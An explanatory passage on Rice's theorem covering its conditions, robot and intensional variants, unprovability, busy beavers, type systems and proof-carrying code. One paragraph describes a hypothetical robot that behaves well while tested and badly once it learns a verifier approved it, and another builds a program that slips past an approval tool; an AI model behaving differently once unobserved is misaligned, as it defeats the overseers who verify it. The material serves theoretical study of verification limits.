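Rice's 1953 proof is about sets of outputs and starts from Theorem 5, which shows that no algorithm can recognise exactly those programs that never give an output. The proof of Theorem 5 uses the halting problem without naming it. From any program m, it builds a program that gives an output if and only if m stops on its own index. An algorithm that could recognise the programs with no outputs could therefore recognise the programs that run forever on their own index, which a diagonal argument shows is impossible.

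Rice then proves the more general Theorem 6. Suppose a class A contains some finite set but omits a larger set that includes it. Then no algorithm can confirm exactly the programs whose output sets are in A. Take the property "gives exactly one output value". The set {5} has it and the larger set {5, 6} does not. From any program n, we can write this:

```
s_n(x):
    if x = 0:
        return 5
    wait until program n gives an output on some input
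    return 6
```

`s_n` waits for program n to give an output by running it on its inputs in stages, like the search for an odd output in the previous section. If program n never gives an output, `s_n` returns 5 on input 0 and nothing on any other input, so it has exactly one output value. If program n gives an output, `s_n` has two output values. If an algorithm confirmed exactly the programs with one output value, we could therefore run it on `s_n` to confirm exactly the programs n with no output, which Theorem 5 rules out.

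Like the wrapper, `s_n` waits for another computation and then changes its behaviour. The wrapper gives no output while it waits, but `s_n` can first list a finite set. This lets Rice compare two sets even when neither is empty.

The final step uses Rice's Theorem 4, which shows that every nonempty semi-decidable class contains a finite set. By Theorem 6, the class must then contain every superset of that finite set, including the set of all natural numbers. Rice's theorem follows, as explained in the previous section.

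Rice's own proof is longer than the wrapper proof, but it shows more about which properties are semi-decidable. One corollary is that no nontrivial semi-decidable class contains the empty set. The wrapper from Case 2 gives the same result for functions. In that case, the empty function has P and b lacks it, so the wrapper has P exactly when a runs forever on i. An algorithm that could confirm every program with P could therefore also confirm every case of a program running forever, which is impossible. For example, if P is "every output it gives is approved", a search will eventually find an unapproved output if there is one, but no algorithm can confirm every program that has none.

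## The conditions on the property: nontriviality and extensionality

The proof uses nontriviality only once, to find a program b whose verdict differs from the verdict on `never`. Nontriviality is usually easy to check, but extensionality needs closer attention because many of the properties people care about concern how a program works as well as what it outputs.

### Nontriviality: one program on each side

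Whether a property is nontrivial does not depend on its importance. "Returns 7 on input 3" is nontrivial because the program that returns 7 on every input has the property and `never` lacks it.

Whether a property is nontrivial depends on all partial computable functions, including those nobody would want to compute. A property that holds for every program a company has sold, or for every program in some restricted language, is still nontrivial if a single contrived program lacks it.

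To show that a property is nontrivial, we need two witnesses, a program that has it and one that lacks it. `never` can always serve as one, so we only have to find the other. *A Constructive Proof of Rice's Theorem and the Halting Problem* (2026) makes two explicit witnesses part of the definition of nontriviality. It uses intuitionistic logic, in which proving that something exists requires an example. It also avoids the previous section's assumption that the empty function either has P or lacks it.

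Finding the second witness is sometimes a research problem. One example is the specification "on every input, returns an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes". The program `never` does not meet it. If Goldbach's conjecture is false, a program that always returns some counterexample meets the specification, so the property is nontrivial and undecidable. If the conjecture is true, no program meets it, and the algorithm that always answers "no" decides the property. We cannot apply Rice's theorem to this specification without a counterexample to the conjecture.

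A badly written specification can be trivial without appearing so. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* gives the example of requiring that the inputs on which a program stops form a recursively enumerable set. Every program meets this requirement, because the recursively enumerable sets are exactly the sets of inputs on which some program stops.

Other specifications contradict themselves. Suppose a program must return 0 on every command that starts with "delete" and a number above 0 on every command that ends with "confirm". No program can do both on "delete all, confirm". A verifier that rejects every program would then be correct, but the developers might keep looking for the fault in their programs. The same paper discusses whether "is moral" could be empty in this way. If a machine had to satisfy everyone's moral views at once, and some of those views conflict, no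 machine would qualify.

### The test for extensionality

To test whether a property is extensional, we ask whether two programs that compute the same function can differ in it. One pair that differs proves that the property is not extensional. To prove that the property is extensional, we take any two programs that compute the same function, suppose that the first has the property, and show that the second must have it too.

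Length and running time fail the test because we can pad a program or add delays without changing what it computes, as in the earlier table of questions. Memory use fails because we can make a program fill a million cells with zeros and then ignore them. The number of internal states of a Turing machine fails because we can add states that the machine never enters.

*On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* proves this for resource limits in general. Suppose a property requires a program to keep its use of some resource below a computable limit that depends on the length of the input. Suppose also that any program can be modified to use more of the resource without changing the function it computes. Then if one program has the property, other programs that compute the same function exceed the limit, so the property is not extensional.

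Whether Rice's theorem applies can depend on a small change of wording. "This program runs in polynomial time" means that its number of steps stays below some fixed power of the input's size, such as its cube, up to a constant factor. This property is not extensional, because adding delays to a program can make it take more than polynomial time without changing the function it computes, so the theorem does not apply. "Some program for this program's function runs in polynomial time" is extensional, because every program for the same function gets the same answer. It is also nontrivial, since `double_a` has it and some computable functions have no polynomial-time program. Rice's theorem therefore applies to this second property.

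Dantsin and Wolpert make a similar distinction for neural networks. They treat running time as a property of the algorithm, but robustness as a property of the function. A network is robust if small changes to its input cause only small changes to its output, so two networks that compute the same function are equally robust. Two such networks also sort their inputs into groups equally well, if a group consists of all the inputs that get the same output.

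### Properties that fail the test

If a property fails the test, Rice's theorem does not apply, and we have to find out in some other way whether the property is decidable. Moyen and Simonsen (2017), in *Computability in the Lattice of Equivalence Relations*, point out that every set of programs counts as a property, so there are uncountably many properties. There are only countably many algorithms, so most properties are undecidable. That does not settle any particular case, and questions that look alike can have different answers:

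| Decidable | Undecidable |
|---|---|
| Does machine M ever move its head left on input w? | Does M on input w ever try to move left from the left-most cell of its tape? |
| Does M, started on a blank tape, ever write a symbol other than the blank? | Does M, started on a blank tape, ever write the symbol $? |
| Does M stop within 300 steps on every input? | Does M stop within a polynomial number of steps on every input? |

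The test for left moves described earlier relies on the machine repeating itself once it has read enough blanks. National Taiwan University's *Homework # 3 Reference Solutions* (2024) give an exact limit. If the head moves at every step, running M for |w| + |Q| + 1 steps is enough, where |w| is the length of the input and |Q| is the number of states. If the head may also stand still, the question is still decidable, but the limit must be larger because M can rewrite one cell several times before moving on.

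The question about the left-most cell comes from UC Davis' *Problem Set 7* and assumes a tape with a left end. To prove it undecidable, we take any machine and make it begin by shifting its input one cell to the right and marking the first cell. Whenever it reaches the mark during the original computation, it steps back to the right, so it doesn't try to leave the tape. When the original machine would stop, the new one instead goes to the mark and tries to move left. The new machine therefore tries to leave the tape if and only if the original one stops.

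A course solution from the University of Chicago shows that it is decidable whether a machine M, started on a blank tape, ever writes a nonblank symbol. Until M writes one, the tape stays blank and M's state alone determines its next step, so if M has m states and has not written a nonblank symbol within m steps, it never will. This argument fails for a specific symbol such as $, and whether M ever writes $ is undecidable by the same reduction used for the exclamation mark in the first section.

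Another problem in the Chicago set is to find an algorithm that decides whether a machine moves left on at least one input. There are infinitely many inputs, but until its first left move the machine reads each symbol only once. We can therefore trace which states it can reach by moving right, and check whether any of them leads to a left move. The 300-step question is also decidable, because a machine can read at most 300 symbols in 300 steps, so we only have to test inputs up to that length.

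For polynomial time, take any program a and input i, and write:

```
t(n):
    run a on i for n steps
    if a has stopped:
        count to 2^n
    return 0
```

If a runs forever on i, t never does the long count and runs in time polynomial in n. If a stops on i, t does the count for every large enough n and takes time exponential in n. An algorithm that recognised polynomial-time programs would therefore decide the halting problem. But t returns 0 on every input in both cases, so this reduction uses only the running time.

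In the decidable cases, the machine can do only a limited amount of computing before the answer is settled. For example, a machine that never moves left cannot reread what it has written, and one that has written nothing can store information only in its state. In the undecidable cases, the machine can carry out any computation first, and the answer can depend on the result.

A property can also be almost extensional. For example, suppose programs 17 and 40 do not double their input. Then the property "doubles its input, or is program 17 or program 40" is not extensional, because other programs that compute the same functions as these two lack it. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* proves that such a property is still undecidable. If an algorithm decided it, we could correct the algorithm's answers for programs 17 and 40 and so decide "doubles its input", which Rice's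 theorem rules out.

### Versions of the theorem that cover how a program works

Properties of how a program computes its function are called intensional, and some researchers have proved versions of Rice's theorem for them. Asperti (2008), in *The intensional content of Rice's theorem*, extended the theorem to running time. This version requires a property to have the same truth value for two programs only when they compute the same function and their running times grow at the same rate, ignoring constant factors. This condition is weaker than extensionality, but every nontrivial property that meets it is still undecidable.

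Asperti's version covers "runs in polynomial time" and "sorts a list in quadratic time". It does not cover "stops on input 7 within 300 steps", because a short delay can change the answer without changing the growth rate. The theorem also depends on the type of machine, because its proof needs an interpreter that can run any program without changing how fast its running time grows. According to *Intensional Kleene and Rice theorems for abstract program semantics* (Baldan, Ranzato and Zhang, 2022), single-tape Turing machines have such an interpreter, but multi-tape ones seem not to.

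As Baldan and colleagues explain, Moyen and Simonsen weakened extensionality in a different way in 2019. In their version, a set is undecidable if it contains every program for some function f and no program for some function g, however it treats all other programs. For example, take the set of programs that double their input or have fewer than 150 symbols. It is not extensional, because padding can move a short program out of it. But it is still undecidable, because it contains every doubling program and no program for any other function whose shortest program has 150 symbols or more.

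This has a consequence for tools that are allowed to make mistakes in one direction. Suppose that `approves` always stops and approves every program that doubles its input, although it may approve other programs too. Let g be a program for any other partial computable function:

```
slips_through(n):
    e = the index of this program
    if approves(e) = "yes":
        run g on n and return its output
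    else:
        return n + n
```

If `approves` rejected this program, the program would double its input, so `approves` would have rejected a doubling program. The tool must therefore approve the program, which then behaves like g. Since g was arbitrary, the tool approves at least one program for *every* partial computable function, including the empty function. A tool can avoid this only by rejecting some correct doubling programs.

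Baldan and colleagues prove a more general version of Rice's theorem in which each program has some abstract description, such as its running time or the relations that hold between its variables. Their version requires that we can fix some of a program's inputs, and run it in an interpreter, without changing the description in any way that matters. The number of different variables that a program uses on a given input is a description that doesn't meet these conditions.

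### When behaviour means a series of actions

So far, a program's behaviour has meant its final output. But a web server answers requests for months, and a drone's controller adjusts the rotors throughout a flight. If these programs run forever, they both compute the empty function. Under this definition, "never sends a message to a stranger" is not extensional, because two programs that never return an output can differ in the messages they send.

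We can fix this by choosing a different function. Let the record of a program on input x be the ordered list of its actions, where an action is anything that affects the outside world. The kth action is a partial computable function of x and k, undefined if the program performs fewer than k actions. The property "never sends a message to a stranger" depends only on this function, so it passes the test for records.

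The wrapper program runs program a on input i and then behaves like program b. If a sends messages during its run, they appear at the start of the wrapper's record, which then differs from b's. The wrapper must therefore simulate a and store its messages in memory instead of sending them. The wrapper's record is then the same as b's if a stops, and empty if a runs forever. The rest of the proof is the same, with the empty record in place of the empty function.

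Whether the simulation is silent depends on what the record contains. If the record includes the time of each action, the wrapper's record differs from b's because the wrapper acts later. If it includes electricity use, a simulation that sends nothing still changes the record. We then have to leave these details out of the record or show that they make no difference to the property.

### The theorem for robots

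Wiedermann and van Leeuwen (2022), in *Validating Non-trivial Semantic Properties of Autonomous Robots*, prove a version of Rice's theorem for robots. A robot in their model repeats a cycle forever, in which it reads signals from its sensors, computes, and sends signals to its motors and other devices. Each cycle takes at most a fixed number of instructions, so the robot always responds in time. A run is an infinite sequence of pairs that record what the robot senses and does in each cycle. Cycles in which it does nothing are included, with the output "nil". The robot has a property if all its possible runs satisfy it.

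Rice's theorem does not apply directly, because these programs never stop and no cycle can wait for a long computation. Wiedermann and van Leeuwen therefore spread the simulation over many cycles, running a few steps of another program in each one. They use two constructions:

- If a robot that idles forever has the property, they take a robot that lacks it. The new robot idles during the simulation, and if the simulated program stops, it starts to behave like the robot that lacks the property.
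- If a robot that idles forever lacks the property, they take a robot that has it. The new robot behaves like that robot while the simulation runs in the background, and if the simulated program stops, it idles forever.

In both constructions, the new robot violates the property if and only if the simulated program stops. An algorithm that decided the property would therefore decide the halting problem. The argument also shows that no algorithm can confirm the property for every robot that has it.

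This requires robots that can simulate any program, or that are connected to an outside computer that can. The property must also be "regular", which means two things. If a run violates the property, it must still do so when we add a period of idling at the start. And if a run that consists only of idling violates the property, it must still do so when we add a finite period of any activity at the start.

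The property "stays still for its first ten cycles" is not regular, because a run in which the robot moves in cycle 3 violates it, but adding ten idle cycles at the start removes the violation. The property is also decidable, since we can try all of the finitely many possible sensor readings over ten cycles. The property "always pulls over within ten cycles of hearing a siren" is regular, because what happened before the siren doesn't affect whether the robot pulls over in time. Wiedermann and van Leeuwen regard acting ethically and obeying traffic law as regular and nontrivial, so in their model no algorithm can decide either one.

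They also consider a verifier that reads the robot's program, tests the robot for any length of time, then gives a verdict. If the robot can observe the verdict, it can behave well until then, and afterwards behave badly if the verdict was "yes" or keep behaving well if it was "no", so the verdict is wrong either way. This result covers any verifier, not just algorithms, but it requires the robot to know that the test is over and what the verdict was.

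### Secrets, harm, deception and goals

"Never outputs this string" is extensional, and it is nontrivial because `never` has it and a program that prints the string lacks it, so Rice's theorem applies. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* considers a stricter requirement, under which a machine must also not reveal secrets through the way it computes. From any machine that meets it, we can build another that writes a secret on its tape, erases it, and then does the same as the first. The two compute the same function, but anyone watching the second machine's tape could read the secret. The stricter property is therefore not extensional, and the paper concludes that Rice's theorem leaves its decidability open.

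For one precise version, "never writes the secret anywhere on its tape", we can settle the question with a wrapper:

```
t(n):
    run a on i, storing all data in a code that never spells the secret
    write the secret
```

This machine writes the secret if and only if a halts on i, so the property is undecidable. The method is also useful for other non-extensional properties, where we check directly whether the wrapper having the property depends on whether a halts.

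Whether a program causes harm depends on the world as well as the program. The same medical advice can be harmless to one patient and fatal to another. One way to make the property precise is to include the patient's circumstances in the input and fix a set H of harmful input-output pairs. The property "never produces a pair in H" is then extensional, and it is nontrivial if some program produces a pair in H. Rice's theorem applies even if no algorithm can recognise harmful pairs, because it allows any class of partial computable functions.

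But harm can also come from how a program computes its outputs. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* describes a self-driving bus carrying schoolchildren that has less than a second to choose a path before it goes over a cliff. Two programs could choose the same path, one in time and the other too late. The paper also mentions a machine that needs a data centre the size of the earth. If delays and energy use count as harm, harmlessness is not extensional. The paper takes a similar view of intelligence, imagining a ChatGPT that needs a year for every reply.

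Whether "intends to deceive" is extensional depends on what we mean by intent. Suppose a chatbot replies only to messages of up to 1,000 characters. It works out what the user believes and chooses replies that will mislead them. Since the number of possible messages is finite, we could store every reply in a table and write a second program that only looks them up. The two programs compute the same function. If intent means choosing a reply *because* it will mislead, only the first program has it, so the property is not extensional. If intent means being disposed to give misleading replies, both programs have it, and the property is extensional. "Gives a false answer to a factual question" is extensional because we can check it by comparing each answer with a fixed set of facts.

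Whether "has a certain goal" is extensional also depends on what it means. If it means that the program contains a representation of the goal that guides its choices, a planner can have the goal while a table of the planner's choices does not. If it means that the program's actions bring the goal about, the property depends only on the record of those actions and on a fixed environment.

A definition based only on actions can also be too loose. Suppose we say a program has a goal if its actions are the best possible under some scoring rule. Every program then has a goal, because a rule can give 1 to exactly the actions the program takes and 0 to all others. "Has some goal" is therefore trivial, and a verifier can decide it by always answering "yes". To get a nontrivial property, we have to name a particular goal or restrict which scoring rules count.

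## The quantifier: all programs, one program, or a chosen class

The sentence "no algorithm can decide whether software is safe" does not specify which software the algorithm has to judge. Even if "safe" has a precise meaning, such as "every output it gives is approved", the sentence can stand for four different questions:

| Question | What varies between instances | Is it decidable? |
|---|---|---|
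| Is program e safe, for any e? | The program | No |
| Does this one program give an approved output on input x, for any x? | The input | It depends on the program |
| Is this one program safe? | Nothing | Yes |
| Is program e safe, for any e in a chosen class? | The program, within the class | It depends on the class |

Rice's theorem applies only to the question in the top row. Rice noted this limit in 1953, right after concluding that no effective general method exists: "Of course there will exist special methods for particular functions."

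The order of the quantifiers "there is" and "for every" makes the difference. The theorem rules out this statement for any nontrivial property of functions:

> There is an algorithm A such that, for every program e, A gives the right verdict on e.

If we swap the quantifiers, we get a statement that is true of every property:

> For every program e, there is an algorithm A that gives the right verdict on e.

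### One program, every input

Suppose we fix a program and ask, for each input x, whether it stops on x. For `double_a` the answer is always "yes". `root` stops only on squares, and an algorithm can recognise a square by trying y = 0, 1, 2 and so on until y * y is at least x. The question is decidable for both programs.

Whether the universal program U stops on a given input is undecidable. The input to U encodes an index e and a number x, and U stops if and only if program e stops on x. An algorithm that could predict, for every input, whether U stops would therefore decide the halting problem. U is one short program, so all the difficulty comes from its inputs. The same is true of a web browser with unlimited memory, because a web page can contain a program, and no algorithm can predict for every page whether its program will finish.

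A program doesn't have to be universal to be unpredictable in this way. In the 1950s Richard Friedberg and Albert Muchnik independently constructed programs for which it is undecidable whether they stop on a given input. This question is still easier than the general halting problem, because an oracle for it would not let us solve the halting problem.

If a program always stops, we can run it to find out what it returns on a given input. Whether it gives an approved output on input x is therefore decidable, as long as some algorithm can tell which outputs are approved.

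The phrase "every input" is easy to misread here. The question "Does `root` stop on every input?" has only one instance, with the answer "no", while "Does `root` stop on input x?" has infinitely many instances, one for each x.

### One program, one question

A yes-or-no question with only one instance is always decidable. Take any program p, and ask whether p squares its input. Here are two algorithms:

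```
answer_yes():
    return "yes"

answer_no():
    return "no"
```

Both algorithms always stop, and one of them gives the right answer. Neither uses p, but decidability only requires that a correct algorithm exist, as in the earlier example of the digits of π. The same argument applies to any finite list of programs, so only a question with infinitely many instances can be undecidable. For ten programs, for example, there are 2^10 = 1,024 possible tables of verdicts, and one of them is correct.

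This is consistent with the existence of `misjudged`, which contains a verifier's code and does the opposite of what the verifier predicts. For every verifier there is a program that it misjudges, but there is no program that every verifier misjudges. Either `answer_yes` or `answer_no` is right about `misjudged`.

The internet forum post *Rice's Theorem says that AIs can't determine much* moves from a claim about all programs to a claim about one. It starts from the correct claim that no agent can reliably analyse the source code of an arbitrary other agent, then suggests that an agent can't determine which decision theory a particular agent uses, even if that agent is its own copy. One reader replies that the theorem doesn't prevent us from proving things about specific programs, such as that a program containing only "return 0" halts. Another objects that the argument would imply that we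 can't show anything about any program.

### From undecidable to unprovable

Knowing that either `answer_yes` or `answer_no` is right doesn't help us much in choosing between them. To choose, we need a proof about the program, and for some programs no such proof exists.

In logic, a theory is a set of axioms with rules for deriving theorems from them. Let P be any nontrivial property of functions, and let T be a theory that can state "program e has P" for each e. Suppose also that T is sound, which means that all its theorems are true, and computably axiomatised, which means that an algorithm can check whether a text is a proof in T. If T could prove or refute "program e has P" for every e, this algorithm would decide I_P:

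```
decide(e):
    for each text, in order of length:
        if the text is a proof in T that program e has P:
            return "yes"
        if the text is a proof in T that program e lacks P:
            return "no"
```

The search would always end, because one of the two proofs would exist, and its verdict would be right because T is sound. Rice's theorem rules out such an algorithm, so there must be a program about which T proves neither statement. There are infinitely many such programs, just as any tool for an undecidable question fails on infinitely many inputs.

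The argument needs all of these assumptions about T. An unsound theory could settle every case by proving falsehoods. A theory whose axioms are all the true statements of arithmetic is sound and settles every question about whether a program stops, but no algorithm can recognise its axioms, so the search could not run. Some properties cannot be stated in T, because there are uncountably many classes of functions but only countably many sentences.

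To construct a specific program whose status T cannot settle, we can use Kleene's recursion theorem, as Pascal Michel does in bbchallenge's *Advanced topics on Busy Beavers*:

```
searcher():
    e = the index of this program
    for each text, in order of length:
        if the text is a proof in T that program e never stops:
            stop
```

If `searcher` stopped, it would have found a proof in T that it never stops. T would then have proved something false, which is impossible because T is sound. So `searcher` never stops, and T can't prove this, since the search would have found the proof. T also can't prove that `searcher` stops, because that is false.

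A wrapper program extends this to other properties:

```
t(n):
    run searcher
    return n * n
```

Since `searcher` never stops, t computes the empty function and does not square its input. But if T has enough axioms for elementary reasoning about programs and could prove that t does not square its input, it could also prove that `searcher` never stops. So T cannot prove or disprove that t squares its input.

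We have just shown that `searcher` never stops by assuming that T is sound, which T cannot prove. If we add this assumption to T as an axiom, the stronger theory proves that `searcher` never stops. But the stronger theory has a `searcher` of its own, and it cannot prove that this new program never stops. A statement about one program is therefore unprovable only relative to a particular theory, whereas the decidability of a question does not depend on which axioms we accept.

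### The Goldbach program

Some programs with an unknown status come from ordinary mathematics:

```
goldbach():
    n = 4
    while n is the sum of two primes:
        n = n + 2
    stop
```

The program finds 4 = 2 + 2, 6 = 3 + 3, 8 = 3 + 5, and so on. Each test ends, because only finitely many pairs of primes are small enough to add up to n. The program therefore stops if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is false. The conjecture is open, so nobody knows whether `answer_yes` or `answer_no` gives the correct answer for this program.

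We know the answer for a slightly different program, in which "two primes" is replaced with "two numbers that each have an odd number of prime factors". Repeated factors count, so 8 = 2 * 2 * 2 has three. This condition is easier to meet, since every prime has one prime factor and therefore qualifies. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *GPT-6 Astra取得哥德巴赫猜想重大突破* (2026), the AI model GPT-6 Astra proved in September 2026 that every even number above 2 meets it. The modified program therefore runs forever.

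If `goldbach` stops, a record of its run proves that it stops, and that record can be checked in any theory that includes basic arithmetic. So if the conjecture can be neither proved nor refuted in some sound theory of this kind, it must be true. Nobody has shown that the conjecture can be neither proved nor refuted from the standard axioms of mathematics.

`goldbach` can run on a very small Turing machine. Adam Yedidia built a version with 4,888 states, which the computer scientist Scott Aaronson announced in *The 8000th Busy Beaver number eludes ZF set theory* in 2016. In November 2024, Yijun Leng reduced a later version to 25 states, as recorded in the Lean community's Zulip Chat Archive (2024).

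### Machines that set theory cannot settle

ZF, or Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory, is a list of axioms from which mathematicians can derive almost all of ordinary mathematics. ZFC is ZF with one more axiom, the axiom of choice. We can write a program that searches through all proofs in ZF and stops if it finds a proof that 0 = 1. This program stops if and only if ZF is inconsistent.

By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, if ZF is consistent, it cannot prove its own consistency, so it cannot prove that this program runs forever. If ZF is also sound, it cannot prove that the program stops. Adding the axiom of choice doesn't help, because ZF and ZFC prove exactly the same Turing machines to run forever, as BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence* explains.

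The smallest known machine of this kind has 215 states. The wiki credits it to Vladimir Reshetnikov, dates it to 21 October 2026, and credits Reshetnikov with a formal verification written with the AI model Claude. The first explicit machine whose behaviour ZFC cannot settle had 7,910 states. Yedidia and Aaronson (2016) described it in *A Relatively Small Turing Machine Whose Behavior Is Independent of Set Theory*. They built it from a different mathematical statement, using a result by Harvey Friedman that has no published proof. Stefan O'Rear reached 748 states in the same month, and Andrew Wade reached 432 in August 2025. Four smaller machines, with 335, 254, 230 and 215 states, appeared between 11 and 21 October 2026.

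A machine from November 2026 with only 192 states halts if and only if New Foundations, a different set theory, is inconsistent (theHigherGeometer, 2026). It is not a new record, because ZF can prove that New Foundations is consistent and therefore that the machine runs forever.

We can prove whether very small machines halt. BB(n) is the largest number of steps taken by any n-state, two-symbol machine that halts when started on a blank tape. Aaronson's survey *The Busy Beaver Frontier* (2020) gives the number of n-state machines as (4n + 1)^(2n), which is about 16.7 trillion for n = 5. BB(5) is 47,176,870, so we can decide whether a 5-state machine halts on a blank tape by running it for that many steps. If it is still running after that, it will never halt.

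To establish that number, researchers had to prove that every 5-state machine that runs longer never halts. Some of these proofs are special methods in Rice's sense, since each deals with just one machine. BusyBeaverWiki's *TMBR* (2026) records that Marcelo Fornet used Claude in July 2026 to translate the proof into Lean, except for the parts covering two machines, Skelet #1 and Skelet #17. The proofs for these two followed later that month.

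BB(6) is unknown. One 6-state machine, called Antihydra, starts with 8 and repeatedly multiplies by 3/2, rounding down. It halts if it has ever produced more than twice as many odd numbers as even ones. BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)* describes this as a problem like the Collatz conjecture, which predicts that repeatedly halving even numbers and replacing each odd number n with 3n + 1 leads to 1 from any positive integer.

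Halting on a blank tape is also decidable for machines with 215 states, because there are finitely many of them. The algorithm that runs each machine for BB(215) steps always gives the right answer. But if ZF is consistent, there is no number b for which it can prove that BB(215) = b, so it cannot prove any specific algorithm correct. If ZF could prove that BB(215) = b, it could also prove that Reshetnikov's machine is still running after b steps and therefore never halts, which would prove ZF's own consistency.

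Nobody knows the smallest n for which ZF cannot determine BB(n). It is at least 6 and at most 215. Aaronson conjectured in 2020 that it is at most 20, and in *BusyBeaver(6) is really quite large* he raises the possibility that it is only 7, 8 or 9.

### A chosen class of programs

A verifier for a chosen class of programs has to be right only about those programs. The proof of Rice's theorem still works if the class contains the wrapper programs, or if an algorithm can turn each wrapper into a program that is in the class and computes the same function.

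Many restrictions on the class of programs therefore leave these properties undecidable. For example, a verifier might only have to judge programs that begin with a comment naming the author. Anyone can add such a comment to a wrapper, so every nontrivial property of functions remains undecidable for this class. Requiring programs to halt on every input excludes the wrappers, since some of them run forever. But Rice proved that no algorithm can decide a nontrivial property of a program's set of outputs, even if it only has to judge programs that always halt.

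The best-known successful restrictions choose a class of programs that all have the desired property, so a verifier for that class can always return "yes". The remaining task is to decide which programs belong to the class, which can be easy because membership may depend on a program's text.

### Type systems

A type is a kind of data, such as number or text. A type error happens when a program applies an operation to the wrong kind of data, as in 7 + "cat". If a language lets programmers run any program without checking its types first, no algorithm can decide which programs will commit a type error. The proof uses a wrapper:

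```
t(n):
    run a on i
    return 7 + "cat"
```

Here t runs a in an interpreter that never commits a type error itself, even if a does. So t commits a type error if and only if a stops on i.

A typed language has rules that give each expression a type based on the types of its parts. For example, 7 is a number and "cat" is text. If x and y are numbers, x + y is a number. No rule gives a type to 7 + "cat", so the type checker rejects any program that contains it. In an "if" statement, the condition must be a true-or-false value, and both branches must return the same type. The checker works through the source code from the smallest expressions to the largest without running the program, so it always stops.

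The language's designers can then prove that no accepted program ever commits a type error. The usual proof first shows that when an accepted program takes a step, the remaining computation still follows the type rules. It then shows that any unfinished program that follows the rules can take another step without a type error. The property "never commits a type error" is nontrivial over all programs, but it holds for every program that the checker accepts.

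The price is that the checker also rejects some programs that would never go wrong:

```
f(n):
    if n + 1 > n:
        return n
    else:
        return 7 + "cat"
```

This program never reaches its last line, because n + 1 is always greater than n. The checker still rejects it, but accepts the one-line program `return n`, which computes the same function. Acceptance is therefore not extensional, so an algorithm can decide it without contradicting Rice's theorem.

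The programmer can fix `f` by deleting the last two lines and the condition, and a more precise checker could have accepted it unchanged. But whether a program is good is undecidable, so any checker that always stops and never accepts a bad program must reject infinitely many good ones.

Some type systems guarantee more than the absence of type errors. One of the replies to the forum post gives Idris and Coq as examples of languages in which every program that passes the type checker halts. (Idris checks this only where the programmer asks for it.) A simple way to guarantee halting is to require that whenever a program calls itself, it does so on a smaller number. That rule excludes this program:

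```
up(n):
    if n ≥ 100:
        return n
    return up(n + 1)
```

`up` stops on every input, but it calls itself on a larger number. To satisfy the checker, the programmer can add a second number that counts down:

```
climb(n, left):
    if left = 0:
        return n
    return climb(n + 1, left - 1)

up(n):
    return climb(n, 100 - n)
```

Here 100 - n is 0 if n is more than 100, since there are no negative numbers. The new `up` computes the same function as the old one. Some functions cannot be rewritten this way, because a language in which every program stops cannot contain its own interpreter.

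### Programs that come with proofs

An app store's gatekeeper could instead ask developers to submit each program with a proof, in some agreed theory T, that the program has the required property. Computer scientists call this proof-carrying code. The gatekeeper only has to check the proof, not find it, by confirming that each line is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by one of T's rules. This check always ends, and if T is sound, every accepted program has the property.

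Suppose the property is "squares its input" and a developer submits this:

```
square(n):
    total = 0
    k = 0
    while k < n:
        total = total + n
        k = k + 1
    return total
```

The proof can cover infinitely many inputs in a few lines by using the fact that total = k * n each time the program reaches the "while" line. This is true at the start, when both sides are 0. If it is true before a pass through the loop, it is true afterwards, because total grows by n and k grows by 1. The loop ends after n passes, when k = n, so the program returns n * n.

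The price depends on the property. If it is semi-decidable, such as "stops on input 0", no good program has to be rejected, because a record of the run can serve as the proof. If it is not semi-decidable, some good programs have no proof in T, since otherwise a search through all proofs would confirm every good program. "Squares its input" is not semi-decidable, and this is a good program with no proof in ZF:

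```
cautious_square(n):
    if one of the first n texts is a proof in ZF that 0 = 1:
        return n * n + 1
    return n * n
```

If ZF is consistent, the condition is never true and the program squares every input. But ZF cannot prove that it does, because such a proof would amount to a proof in ZF that ZF is consistent. The developer can solve the problem by deleting the check.

Rewriting does not always help. Suppose the gatekeeper requires a proof in T that the program stops on every input. An algorithm can list all the programs that have such a proof. Let d be a program that, on input n, runs the nth program in this list on n and adds 1 to the result. If T is sound, every program in the list stops on every input, so d does too. But for every n, d and the nth program give different outputs on input n, so no program in the list computes the same function as d, and the gatekeeper must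 reject every program that does.

The gatekeeper also relies on the proof checker. On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, and Lean accepted it. De Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the disproof exploited a bug in Lean's kernel, the small component that checks every proof. It also got past a week-old version of an independent checker, which had an unrelated bug.

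A checker is a single program, so Rice's theorem doesn't rule out proving it correct. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes building a formally verified checker for Lean proofs. The Lean community used the checker in November 2026 to check an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

Even with a correct checker, the gatekeeper learns only that the program has the property as written, which may differ from the property intended. Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, demonstrates this with a deliberately misleading version of Goldbach's conjecture. Instead of requiring two primes to add up to the given even number, it requires their sum minus that number to equal 0. In Lean, as in `up`, subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one gives 0, so 6 - 20 is 0. The primes 3 and 3 therefore satisfy the statement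 for 20, and for every other even number from 6 up. All six checkers in the experiment accepted the proof.

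## What the programming language must be able to do

To prove Rice's theorem, we wrote a wrapper in the same language as the programs the verifier checks. Any general-purpose language allows this if memory is unlimited, but more restricted languages and some kinds of neural network may not.

### Translating Turing machines into a language

Dantsin and Wolpert state the theorem for every language that has an acceptable numbering. Let φ_e be the function that Turing machine e computes, and let α_e be the function that program e in the other language computes. The numbering α is acceptable if there are total computable functions f and g such that, for every e,

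α_e = φ_{f(e)} and φ_e = α_{g(e)}

So f compiles programs in the language into Turing machines, and g compiles Turing machines into programs in the language. Rogers (1958) studied such numberings, then called Gödel numberings, in *Gödel numberings of partial recursive functions*.

Suppose a verifier decided some nontrivial extensional property of programs in the new language. To find out whether the function that Turing machine e computes has the property, we could compute g(e) and run the verifier on it. This would decide a nontrivial property of the functions that Turing machines compute, which Rice's theorem rules out. The argument needs only g and the assumption that every program in the language computes some partial computable function, so it does not need f.

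Python with unlimited memory meets the condition, because we can turn any Turing machine into a Python program that stores the machine's table of rules and follows it. For a new language or a type of neural network, we have to check whether some algorithm can translate every Turing machine into it.

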